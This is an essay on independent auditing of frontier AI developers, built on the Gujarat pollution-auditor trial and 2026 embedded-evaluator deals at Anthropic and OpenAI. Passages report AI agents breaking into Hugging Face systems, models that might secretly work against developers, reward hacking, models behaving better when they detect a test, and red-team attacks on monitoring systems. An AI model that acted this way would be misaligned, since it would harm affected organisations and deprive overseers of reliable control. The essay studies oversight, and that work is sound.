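Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat chose and paid their own pollution auditors, much as large AI developers will under Illinois's law. Duflo, Greenstone and two colleagues worked with Gujarat's regulator on a trial that took control of the choice of auditor and the fee away from about half the factories. Their 2013 paper, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that auditors hired by factories often reported illegal pollution as legal. Most of this false reporting stopped when factories lost this control, and the dirtiest factories then polluted less.

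### An audit for less than it cost

The Gujarat High Court set up the audit system in 1996 because government inspections were not controlling pollution. Every year, a factory with high pollution potential had to hire a private audit firm. The firm visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent its report to the factory and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

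The court had foreseen the conflict of interest. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certification.

Judging by the price of audits, these safeguards weren't working. A proper audit of a textile factory cost about 40,000 rupees, or $800 at the time. Factories paid 24,000 on average, and some auditors would supply a report for as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. The regulator thought the reports were useless and barely reviewed them. Factory owners then asked the High Court to abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator was not following up on them, but they lost the case.

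### Four changes at once

The trial covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them in textiles. The researchers picked 233 at random for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system ran for two years, 2009 and 2010, and differed in four ways:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that one.
2. A central pool of money raised for the study paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
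3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also took repeat readings at some factories audited under the old system. The auditors there had no warning, so the comparison shows what they reported when they thought nobody would check.

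The results were most striking for airborne particles. Auditors under the old system reported that 93% of factories were within the legal limit, but in the repeat readings 59% were above it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' figures were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. Some factories were far cleaner than their auditors reported. Overstating a client's pollution is hard to explain as a favor, so these auditors may have been writing down plausible numbers without measuring anything.

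Auditors reported about 85% of readings across all the pollutants as within the limits, but only about 56% of repeat readings were. The difference of 29 percentage points is the rate of false passes, which the new system reduced by 23 points, or about 80%. Under the new system, 39% of auditors' particle readings were just under the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat readings, so some auditors were evidently still making figures up.

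The new system changed how firms reported and did not just attract more honest ones. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems and found that the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal under the new one.

### Cleaner where the regulator was strict

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of factories. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

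The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because the improvement came almost entirely from the dirtiest factories. The way the regulator responded to violations probably explains this. When a factory exceeded a limit by less than half, the regulator threatened closure or cut off its utilities less than 10% of the time. When pollution was more than ten times the limit, it did so over 70% of the time. More accurate audits therefore gave factories little reason to clean up unless they were among the worst polluters.

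The evidence on pollution is weaker than the evidence on reporting. A few very dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the difference. Capping the highest 1% of readings reduces the effect to 0.11 standard deviations, which is borderline statistically significant. Duflo and colleagues think the high readings are real because those factories had a record of violations.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped as soon as the bonus began, so the bonus may have had an effect of its own. The trial was also short, and auditors might have started to collude with the people checking them over a longer period. Still, the regulator found the results convincing enough to make random assignment part of its audit rules in 2015.

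### When a truthful report pays

The result makes sense as a comparison between what an auditor can lose by lying and what it can lose by telling the truth. A truthful report pays when

chance of being checked × penalty for a false report ≥ value of the business lost.

Suppose an AI auditor expects $5 million in future fees from a developer that will switch auditors if it gets a bad report. If there is a 10% chance that someone checks the report, the penalty needed to deter a false one is at least $50 million. An audit firm with $10 million in assets can't pay that, so the chance of a check would have to rise to 50%. The government could revoke the firm's license instead, but the firm would lose only the profit on its future audits.

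Gujarat's reform used repeat readings to raise the chance that an auditor's work would be checked, which had been almost zero. Under random assignment and fixed pay, a factory could no longer reward a lenient auditor by hiring it again, so an honest auditor no longer risked losing most of the business it could have lost before. A small penalty was then enough to make honest reporting the better choice for an auditor. The most accurate auditors earned only 17,500 rupees (about $350) more per audit than the least accurate.

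Higher pay alone would probably have achieved little, since auditors could have taken the extra money and reported the same figures. Duflo and colleagues cite research on hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, where higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

The condition assumes that auditors lie deliberately. The psychologist Max Bazerman and colleagues have argued that auditors who are closely involved with a client can't stay impartial even if they try. Gujarat's auditors spent three days a year at a factory, so the trial provides little evidence about an evaluator who works among a developer's staff for months and comes to like them.

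### Rating agencies and breast implants

A better-known failure had the same structure as Gujarat's old system. Before 2008, rating agencies overrated mortgage securities while being paid by the sellers. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury et al., 2026) describes how a bank that did not get a top rating from one agency would go to another.

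Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that support this explanation. One found that within a single agency, the team that monitored existing ratings judged complex debt securities more accurately than the team that dealt with new business. The other compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors, and found that their ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

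In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign a credit rating agency to each new complex security. The final Dodd-Frank Act replaced this with a study of the idea, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) never set up the board. Even after a financial crisis, then, it was politically difficult to stop issuers from choosing the agencies they paid.

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. European law required it to hire a private certifier, and it chose the German company TÜV Rheinland. TÜV's inspectors visited eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced their visits in advance, so PIP's staff could hide the industrial silicone. TÜV checked PIP's quality system but did not test the implants. French government inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, by which time several hundred thousand women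 around the world had the company's implants.

PIP went bankrupt that year, so many victims sued TÜV instead. TÜV argued that PIP had deceived it too and that it had done everything the rules required. In *Schmitt v. TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the European Court of Justice held that a certifier had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read the manufacturer's business records, but that it had to act on signs that a device might break the rules. The court left it to national law whether victims could get damages.

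Germany's highest civil court then rejected the claim of the woman who had brought the case. In France, a Paris appeals court found TÜV negligent in 2021 and held it liable to some of the victims. Victims could sue the certifier, but whether they won depended on the country, and the litigation took more than ten years. A certifier that expects any penalty to be so late and uncertain has less reason to risk losing a client by being strict. The EU has since required certifiers of such devices to carry out surprise inspections at least once every five years.

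### Checking an AI audit

Assigning auditors and paying them from a pool should work much the same way for AI as for pollution. The repeat readings are harder to copy, because no similar measurement shows whether a model is safe enough to release. With pollution, if an auditor reports 140 milligrams of particles and a second team finds 400 a week later, the auditor probably lied or made a serious mistake.

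AI is easier to check than a factory in one respect. Chimney smoke changes from hour to hour, but a developer can keep an exact copy of a model, and a second assessor can run the same test on it months later. This would expose an auditor who invented test results. But two honest assessors can still disagree about how much risk the same results show. They can also both be wrong, because if one assessor's tests miss a model's hidden objective, the other's may miss it too.

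If checks miss some false reports, the condition becomes

chance of a check × chance that the check exposes a false report × penalty ≥ value of the business lost.

If a check exposed only one false report in five, the penalty needed to deter the hypothetical auditor with $5 million at stake would rise from $50 million to $250 million. No evaluation nonprofit could pay that, so reducing what an honest auditor stands to lose is even more important in AI than in Gujarat.

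A bonus for accuracy could be harmful in AI auditing. In Gujarat, auditors' reports were compared with measurements of the actual pollution, but an AI auditor's bonus would often have to depend on agreement with a second assessor's opinion. This would encourage both the auditor and the assessor to give the conventional answer.

Random checks are also more likely to miss an auditor who does few audits. If each reading has a 20% chance of being checked, an auditor who takes ten readings has an 89% chance that at least one will be checked. At the same rate, an AI auditor that does two audits a year has only a 36% chance. A regulator could check every audit of a frontier developer, since there would be few of them, but this would need twice as many experts.

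Kalkar and colleagues suggest testing evaluators the way forensic laboratories test their analysts, on samples with known answers. Some of these tests could be hidden in an evaluator's ordinary work. They acknowledge that an evaluator who applies a method perfectly can still get a misleading answer if the method is poor. They would also let evaluators report that the evidence was insufficient, so that a developer could not pass by withholding information. Withholding is a concern because *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that even the best outside assessments of AI use less confidential company information than audits in established industries do.

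Gujarat also had a regulator that sometimes cut off a factory's electricity. An accurate AI audit that leads to a small fine or nothing may not change what the developer does.

### Separating payment from choice

Kalkar and colleagues propose a compulsory fund to pay for the work of independent verification organizations (IVOs). They work for groups involved in AI evaluation, which might benefit from such a fund. It would operate like this:

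1. A law makes AI companies pay fees in advance, based on how much work their systems are likely to require.
2. A licensing body decides which IVOs are qualified for which kinds of work.
3. Qualified IVOs bid for an evaluation by submitting a plan. A committee first rejects the inadequate plans, and compares costs only among the rest.
4. The fund's administrator assigns an IVO. The company can object if it has evidence of a conflict of interest or a lack of expertise, but it can't choose a replacement.
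5. The administrator pays the IVO as it completes agreed stages of the work, whatever it finds.
6. A separate reserve pays for repeat tests, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator can block them.

An IVO would not earn more for finding more faults, either, which removes an incentive to exaggerate. The administrator would not see the findings. The fees have precedents. US drug companies have paid toward the government's review of their products since 1992, and public companies pay for the board that inspects their auditors.

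*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists policy memo by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, proposes a similar plan. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors and assign them to audits. The main difference is that companies would choose whether to pay the fees that fund it. This might make the plan easier to pass, but a developer that expected a bad report could stay out and hire its own auditor. Gujarat's factories could not legally opt out, although about 30% of those in the trial submitted no audit in a given year.

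| | Gujarat's old system | Gujarat's trial | Kalkar and colleagues' fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the terms? | Government | Government | Lawmakers and a standards body |
| Who sees the evidence? | The auditor | The auditor; checkers repeat a fifth of readings | The IVO; the licensing body gets its full report |
| Who decides that there was a breach? | The regulator | The regulator | Regulators and courts |
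| What follows from a breach? | Anything from a letter to closure | The same | Whatever regulators and courts impose |
| Who pays the enforcer? | The factory | A central pool | AI companies, through the fund |

Both plans go further than evaluators themselves have asked. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, says evaluators should not accept payment that depends on their findings. A flat fee meets this condition, but the developer can still hire a different evaluator the next year.

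A pool wouldn't remove every temptation, either. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, imagines an evaluator who worries that the developer won't invite him back, and who is offered a job by the developer during the evaluation at four times his salary. Having an outside body assign evaluators would address the worry about future invitations but wouldn't prevent the job offer. Even an evaluator funded entirely by donations may need a developer's goodwill to get access to its models, unless the law guarantees that access.

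### Too few auditors, and who assigns them

One objection is that there aren't enough qualified auditors to assign. *Earned Trust through AI System Assurance* (2024), a report by the US Commerce Department's NTIA, recorded this complaint two years before the first state laws on AI auditors. Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) found the same people and donors behind many of the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve members. Assigning one of these groups at random would stop a developer from picking a favorite, but wouldn't help much if the groups all overlooked the same risks.

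Better pay might attract more auditors. In Gujarat, once the fee covered the cost of the work, more auditors volunteered than the trial could use. But Gujarat had plenty of chemists and environmental engineers, whereas frontier AI has no surplus of evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues propose spending part of the fund on training and on grants to new evaluators, but this would take years to have much effect.

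While auditors are scarce, moving them to a different developer every year is wasteful, because it takes a long time to learn how a frontier developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complex clients. An auditor with a fixed three-year term, for example, could use what it learned in the first year without having to please the developer to keep the job. The shortage is also a problem under the present system, so it isn't a good reason to let developers choose their auditors.

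The more serious objection is that whoever assigns the auditors could abuse the power. A government could send a lenient auditor to a developer it liked and a hostile one to a developer that had criticized it. The Federation of American Scientists memo warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent and more open to partisan influence, but still proposes putting the clearinghouse under government oversight.

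Kalkar and colleagues would give the fund's administrator its own governance and set fixed terms for members of the committee that assigns the work. Their model is the board that inspects US financial auditors, but its record raises some doubts. The SEC removed the board's chairman in 2021, a few months after a change of president, and the next chair left at the SEC's request in 2025, after another change of president. Some of the board's staff also leaked its list of planned audit inspections to the accounting firm KPMG, which paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

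Choosing auditors by lottery would leave less room for favoritism. The researchers in Gujarat assigned auditors at random, and anyone can check whether a public draw was fair. But a randomly chosen auditor may know little about the risk in question, which is why Kalkar and colleagues want the committee to consider expertise. A reasonable compromise is to draw lots among the auditors licensed for each type of risk. A government that wanted lenient audits would then have to license lenient auditors, which is slower and easier to notice than influencing a single assignment.

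## Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In the second half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting staff from outside organizations work on their premises and examine models, records and internal systems that few outsiders had seen before. These embedded evaluators are supposed to have nearly the same access as an employee and to publish what they find. No regulator assigned them, whereas researchers assigned the auditors in Gujarat's trial. Their rights come from agreements with the companies they assess, which largely determine what they can discover and how much of it the public learns.

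### What the chief executives promised

Both companies made their promises in September, after OpenAI's AI agents broke into systems at Hugging Face. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier developer give "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of outside evaluators, and committed Anthropic to doing so immediately (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would check whether a company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Amodei also saw them as the way to verify any promise to slow down.

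OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on September 12, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

The term "employee-like" left much undecided. An engineer at an AI company can usually read internal messages and question colleagues, but can't publish what she learns. An evaluator needs the same access without the same duty of confidentiality. Neither pledge settled which secrets an evaluator could reveal, so the companies still had to decide.

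### METR's terms at Anthropic

Anthropic gave the first such access to METR, a nonprofit that had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. The company announced the arrangement on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), saying it wanted to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) confirms that six METR staff have company equipment and workspace.

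*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Sizov, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives the main terms of METR's access to Anthropic. METR can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. METR publishes its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic can't veto them.

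Anthropic can, however, require METR to remove information in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may tell the public about these redactions and whether it considers them justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

METR accepts no cash from AI companies, but it accepts free tokens, the units in which developers sell use of their models. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, but gives them less access and weaker publication rights.

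These terms come close to Amodei's pledge on access but are weaker on permanence, because Anthropic offered the arrangement voluntarily and no law stops it from withdrawing. Ending the arrangement would be embarrassing, especially for a company that has asked its competitors to make similar ones. Gradually answering fewer of METR's questions would attract much less attention.

### Four narrower agreements at OpenAI

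OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a separate job:

- Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. It is investigating whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR is looking for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts at tasks. METR can set its own priorities within that run. It has also provisionally agreed to test OpenAI's monitoring systems.
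- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

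Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually specific about the pilot's terms. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and pays for computing but not for their time. These staff can see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, along with the written reasoning that models produce before they answer. They can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce says this is "not comparable" to employee-like access. But it can publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which makes quiet obstruction riskier for OpenAI.

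OpenAI receives Transluce's report before publication and can ask for redactions of any non-public information, a much broader category than those Anthropic announced. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. Transluce will send a complete version of the report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI's general rules for the program also allow it to ask assessors to delay publication.

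Apollo Research negotiated the right to explain its working conditions publicly and treats this right as essential in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but it cannot request a removal merely because a finding is unfavorable.

Its rules about employees are stricter. If someone whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts the assessors, the assessors must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer tells an assessor that managers ignored a warning about a model. If the only other evidence is in messages that Apollo can't read, OpenAI can keep the warning out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo could then say only that OpenAI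 had declined to confirm something and how this limited Apollo's conclusions.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, made a similar criticism in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and none could read Slack, the company's internal messaging system. OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for embedded evaluations, that assessors could ask to speak to people not on the approved list, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

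OpenAI has a legitimate security reason to limit access. Anyone who can read everything at a frontier developer is a target for thieves, and METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models, though it believed they got no sensitive information. But security can't explain why an assessor who already works on site and reads unreleased models' reasoning needs permission to talk to an engineer. OpenAI's program may well satisfy the White House Accord, which calls only for an external auditor or evaluator, but it doesn't satisfy Altman's pledge.

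### What METR found at Anthropic

METR criticized Anthropic's evidence before METR had a team inside the company. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models automating research posed very little risk of a catastrophe. Part of the argument relied on a survey of how staff used the models, which METR found too small and poorly worded to support much. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence that had appeared since Anthropic's report. It would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in the report alone.

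On October 20 METR published another review, this time of whether Anthropic's models might cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' wishes. Its best guess was again that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July, but it attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities, and less to safeguards or training. It called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and wasn't confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk. METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version.

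METR's largest project at Anthropic examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. If each generation of AI helps build a better one, progress could become too fast for people to supervise. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the question from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use.

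METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate relied on an index that combines scores on many tests. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, but called this substantially uncertain.

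The access also exposed a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts. In August Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its work considerably, though by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version of the same report was just below two, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement accurately reflected Anthropic's best guess but left out most of the uncertainty, which an outsider could hardly have noticed without reading both versions.

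METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on November 5 with the main assessment. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### Most of the best evidence stayed secret

Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company could redact any non-public information in this assessment. That right was broader than the one Anthropic described in its October announcement, perhaps because METR had started the work two months earlier. Anthropic said it removed the information because it could speed up other AI developers.

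This reason is plausible. If a document explains how Anthropic doubled its rate of progress, a competitor could use it to do the same, and a safety report that sped up the whole industry would defeat its purpose. But the same reason applies to almost everything an outsider would want to know about research speed. A developer can raise this objection whenever the danger is that AI is improving too fast, because the best evidence of that danger is usually also useful to rivals.

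METR was allowed to include a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are, but they can't judge how METR interpreted the missing evidence, much of which had several plausible interpretations. They can't check whether METR was too kind to Anthropic or exaggerated the acceleration. In economists' terms, the access made the facts observable to six more people without making them verifiable to anyone else.

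The redactions don't seem to have protected Anthropic from embarrassment. METR published its view that the August report had understated the acceleration, and newspapers and politicians took notice. Five days later, on November 10, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It attributed the decision to its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not to anything observed in current models. METR's assessment may have influenced the timing, but by explaining the decision this way, Anthropic avoided conceding that its earlier models had crossed a threshold.

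Anthropic was less accommodating when a parliament asked for the evidence. The House of Commons committee responsible for business and technology wrote to the company about the redactions on November 27. White (2026), replying for Anthropic on December 4, broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but declined to give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White acknowledged that withholding this material makes METR's work hard for others to verify, and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, can demand documents relevant to a provider's legal duties.

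### Would an insider have caught the breach?

The best argument for embedding evaluators is that the worst problems can occur before a company releases a model. In the past, outside evaluators mostly tested the final version, shortly before release. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which happened much earlier in development.

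It gives three general reasons. A dangerous model might do damage while only the company's staff are using it, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of a model, and a test of the model alone can't reveal this. Finally, models can sometimes detect that they are being tested and behave better as a result.

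Apollo Research had an interest in this conclusion, since it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator itself. The argument about timing still shows that early access is necessary, because nobody can find an early problem by testing only the final product. It doesn't show that early access would have been enough. OpenAI's own staff had reportedly raised concerns months before the breach, and they had more access than any evaluator is likely to get. But they did not have the power to make managers act or the freedom to tell the public.

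An embedded evaluator may have that freedom, but OpenAI's rules on publication weaken it in the cases that concern Apollo Research most. Transluce can't publish findings about internal-only models, and Apollo can't freely publish what employees tell it. If either finds a serious danger in an unreleased model, the first people to learn the details will be OpenAI's executives and a committee of its parent foundation's board.

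Small teams can find real weaknesses when they have the right access. In March, a single METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR published similar results from OpenAI, where a METR employee had worked for three weeks with someone from the research group Redwood Research. These exercises resemble Gujarat's repeat readings more than most AI evaluations do, because a monitor either catches a staged attack or misses it.

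After an incident, an outside investigator needs the AI agents' records before anyone deletes or edits them. METR carried out what it called a brief independent investigation of how the agents in the Hugging Face breach behaved, reasoned and worked together. METR doesn't take cash from the companies it studies, but OpenAI and others have given it model access and free tokens for its research. An investigator that depends on the company it is investigating for records and computing can reach an honest conclusion, but the company can influence how much the investigator examines. US plane crash investigators, by contrast, can subpoena an airline's records.

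### The comparison with bank examiners

Amodei and Anthropic both compared embedded evaluators with the government examiners who work inside large banks. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency keeps resident examiners at the biggest national banks. The examiners have desks there, read internal reports and attend meetings, much as METR's staff now do at Anthropic.

The evaluators have little else in common with bank examiners. By law, bank examiners can look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, and obstructing an examination is a crime. If they find unsafe practices, their agency can fine the bank, remove its executives or order it to end the practices. A bank can't send its examiners home or choose which employees they may question.

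| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors | Resident bank examiners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the terms? | Anthropic writes its safety policy; METR agrees to the conditions of access | OpenAI and each assessor agree on a scope | Legislators and regulators |
| Who sees the evidence? | METR; the public sees a redacted report | The assessor, within its scope; a board committee gets Transluce's full report | The examiners and their agency |
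| Who decides that there was a breach? | METR gives an opinion | The assessors give opinions | The agency, subject to the courts |
| What follows from a breach? | Bad publicity | Bad publicity, perhaps pressure from the board | Orders, fines, removal of executives |
| Who pays the enforcer? | METR's donors; Anthropic supplies tokens | Transluce takes no fee; OpenAI covers its computing costs | Banks, through compulsory fees |

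The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which examines US banks, is funded mainly by fees from the banks it supervises. The banks have to pay these fees whatever the examiners find. This resembles the pooled funding that some reformers want for AI auditors.

Evaluators do have one advantage over bank examiners, which is that they publish their findings. Bank examination reports are confidential, and a bank is not allowed to disclose its own rating. This secrecy is tolerable because examiners can refer problems to an agency with the power to fix them. An embedded evaluator has no such power and can influence a company only through what it tells others, so redactions weaken METR much more than secrecy weakens a bank examiner.

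Suppose a developer would gain $200 million by skipping a promised safety test, and the worst consequence is a critical report that costs it $50 million in lost business. (Both figures are invented.) It would still gain $150 million even if an embedded evaluator were certain to catch it. Better access for evaluators raises the chance of detection, but once that chance is high, only a larger penalty can add much deterrence.

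Even examiners who can impose penalties sometimes fail, because legal powers help only if examiners are willing to use them in time. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, its supervisors had 31 unresolved criticisms of it. They had identified many of the problems that helped cause the collapse but had been slow to force the bank to fix them.

### Can METR check Anthropic?

The researcher SE Gyges answered this question with a flat no on September 16, a month before Anthropic announced the detailed terms. Gyges argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, too small, and present only as long as Anthropic wants it there.

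METR itself had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research center shared with some of them. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to withdraw. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding through a program at the RAND Corporation to Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders are investors in Anthropic. The free tokens are also worth money, even if METR never resells them.

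Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially. METR appears to meet this test better than most auditors would, since it takes no fees and raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August. Friendship is harder to rule out, and it can bias even an evaluator who means to be fair.

METR's published work can be cited as evidence both for and against capture. METR called its client's report "far from adequate" and said publicly that the client had understated how fast it was moving, which a captured evaluator would be unlikely to do. But in its May, October and November reviews, METR criticized Anthropic's evidence and then agreed that the risk was low. The risk may really have been low, or people who like Anthropic's staff may be more willing to criticize a survey than to call their friends' work dangerous.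 The redactions make it difficult for an outsider to tell which.

The objection about size is partly right. METR said it had about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. But a small team can still learn a lot by sampling. If one in every 100 tasks performed by Anthropic's AI agents involved serious misbehavior, reading the records of 300 randomly chosen tasks would give a 95% chance of finding at least one case. If the rate were one in 100,000, METR would have to read about 300,000 records for the same chance, and would need AI tools to do most of the reading. Six people can therefore assess how a company normally behaves much better than they can rule out a rare but terrible incident.

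Gyges calls revocable access the least serious of these problems, but it may be the most important for enforcement. More money, stricter rules on conflicts or a second evaluator would reduce the other two. As long as Anthropic can end the arrangement, even an evaluator with no friends there has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. Revocable access is common, as in the earlier pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, where any company could withdraw partway through for any reason. Companies could also remove non-public information, and METR noted a removal only when it considered the material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

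METR has been fairly modest about its own role. In 2024, before it had this kind of access, it clarified that it had never meant to claim to have audited anyone or to be providing meaningful oversight. It now has that access but still describes its work as risk assessment. The stronger claims, including the analogy with bank supervisors, came mostly from Anthropic.

The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra thinks that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra points out that companies don't make structured safety claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, and that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. A good score on an alignment test may mean only that the model learned to game the test. Cotra concludes that companies should publish more of the evidence, so that many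 researchers can argue about it and standards can develop. An embedded evaluator who reads everything but publishes only a verdict helps less with this than one who can share the data.

### Minimum conditions, and an arbiter

Evaluators have tried to stop developers from dictating terms by agreeing on some of their own. AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI, so readers can see how far the pilot met the standard.

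A common standard makes agreements easier to compare, which matters when two companies use "embedded" for quite different levels of access. But a developer that falls short faces no automatic consequences, so evaluators can enforce the standard mainly by refusing the work. This could be effective now, because companies that signed the Accord must hire an external auditor by the end of December and would like a respected one. Refusal works only if the evaluators act together. If three refuse and a fourth accepts, the developer still gets its assessment, probably from the evaluator least troubled by the restrictions.

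Developers and evaluators can disagree even under a good agreement, and at present the developer usually wins. Kalkar and colleagues observe that developers largely control what evaluators assess, who does the testing and what the public learns, and that independent evaluation relies on the companies' goodwill. They propose a binding arbiter to settle disputes over access and findings. At OpenAI, Transluce can take a complaint to executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee. Unlike an outside arbiter, the committee is tied to the company, because its members sit on the board of the foundation that controls OpenAI.

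An arbiter could help in cases like the November assessment. Anthropic considered the redactions necessary, and neither the public nor a parliamentary committee could test that judgment. An arbiter could read the full report in private, as American judges sometimes do when the government refuses to release a document, and judge whether each passage would help a competitor. If an exact figure would help a competitor but a rough range would not, the arbiter could order the company to allow publication of the range.

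Without a new law, Anthropic and METR could agree in a contract to accept an arbitrator's decisions on redactions and refused requests. Courts usually enforce such decisions. The arbitrator would need technical expertise and tight security, and would have to decide quickly, since a finding about a model becomes much less useful once a newer model replaces it. But a developer could decline to renew the contract after losing a few decisions. The arbitrator would have lasting power over a developer only if a law required embedded evaluation.

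## Compulsory insurance, with insurers as the enforcers

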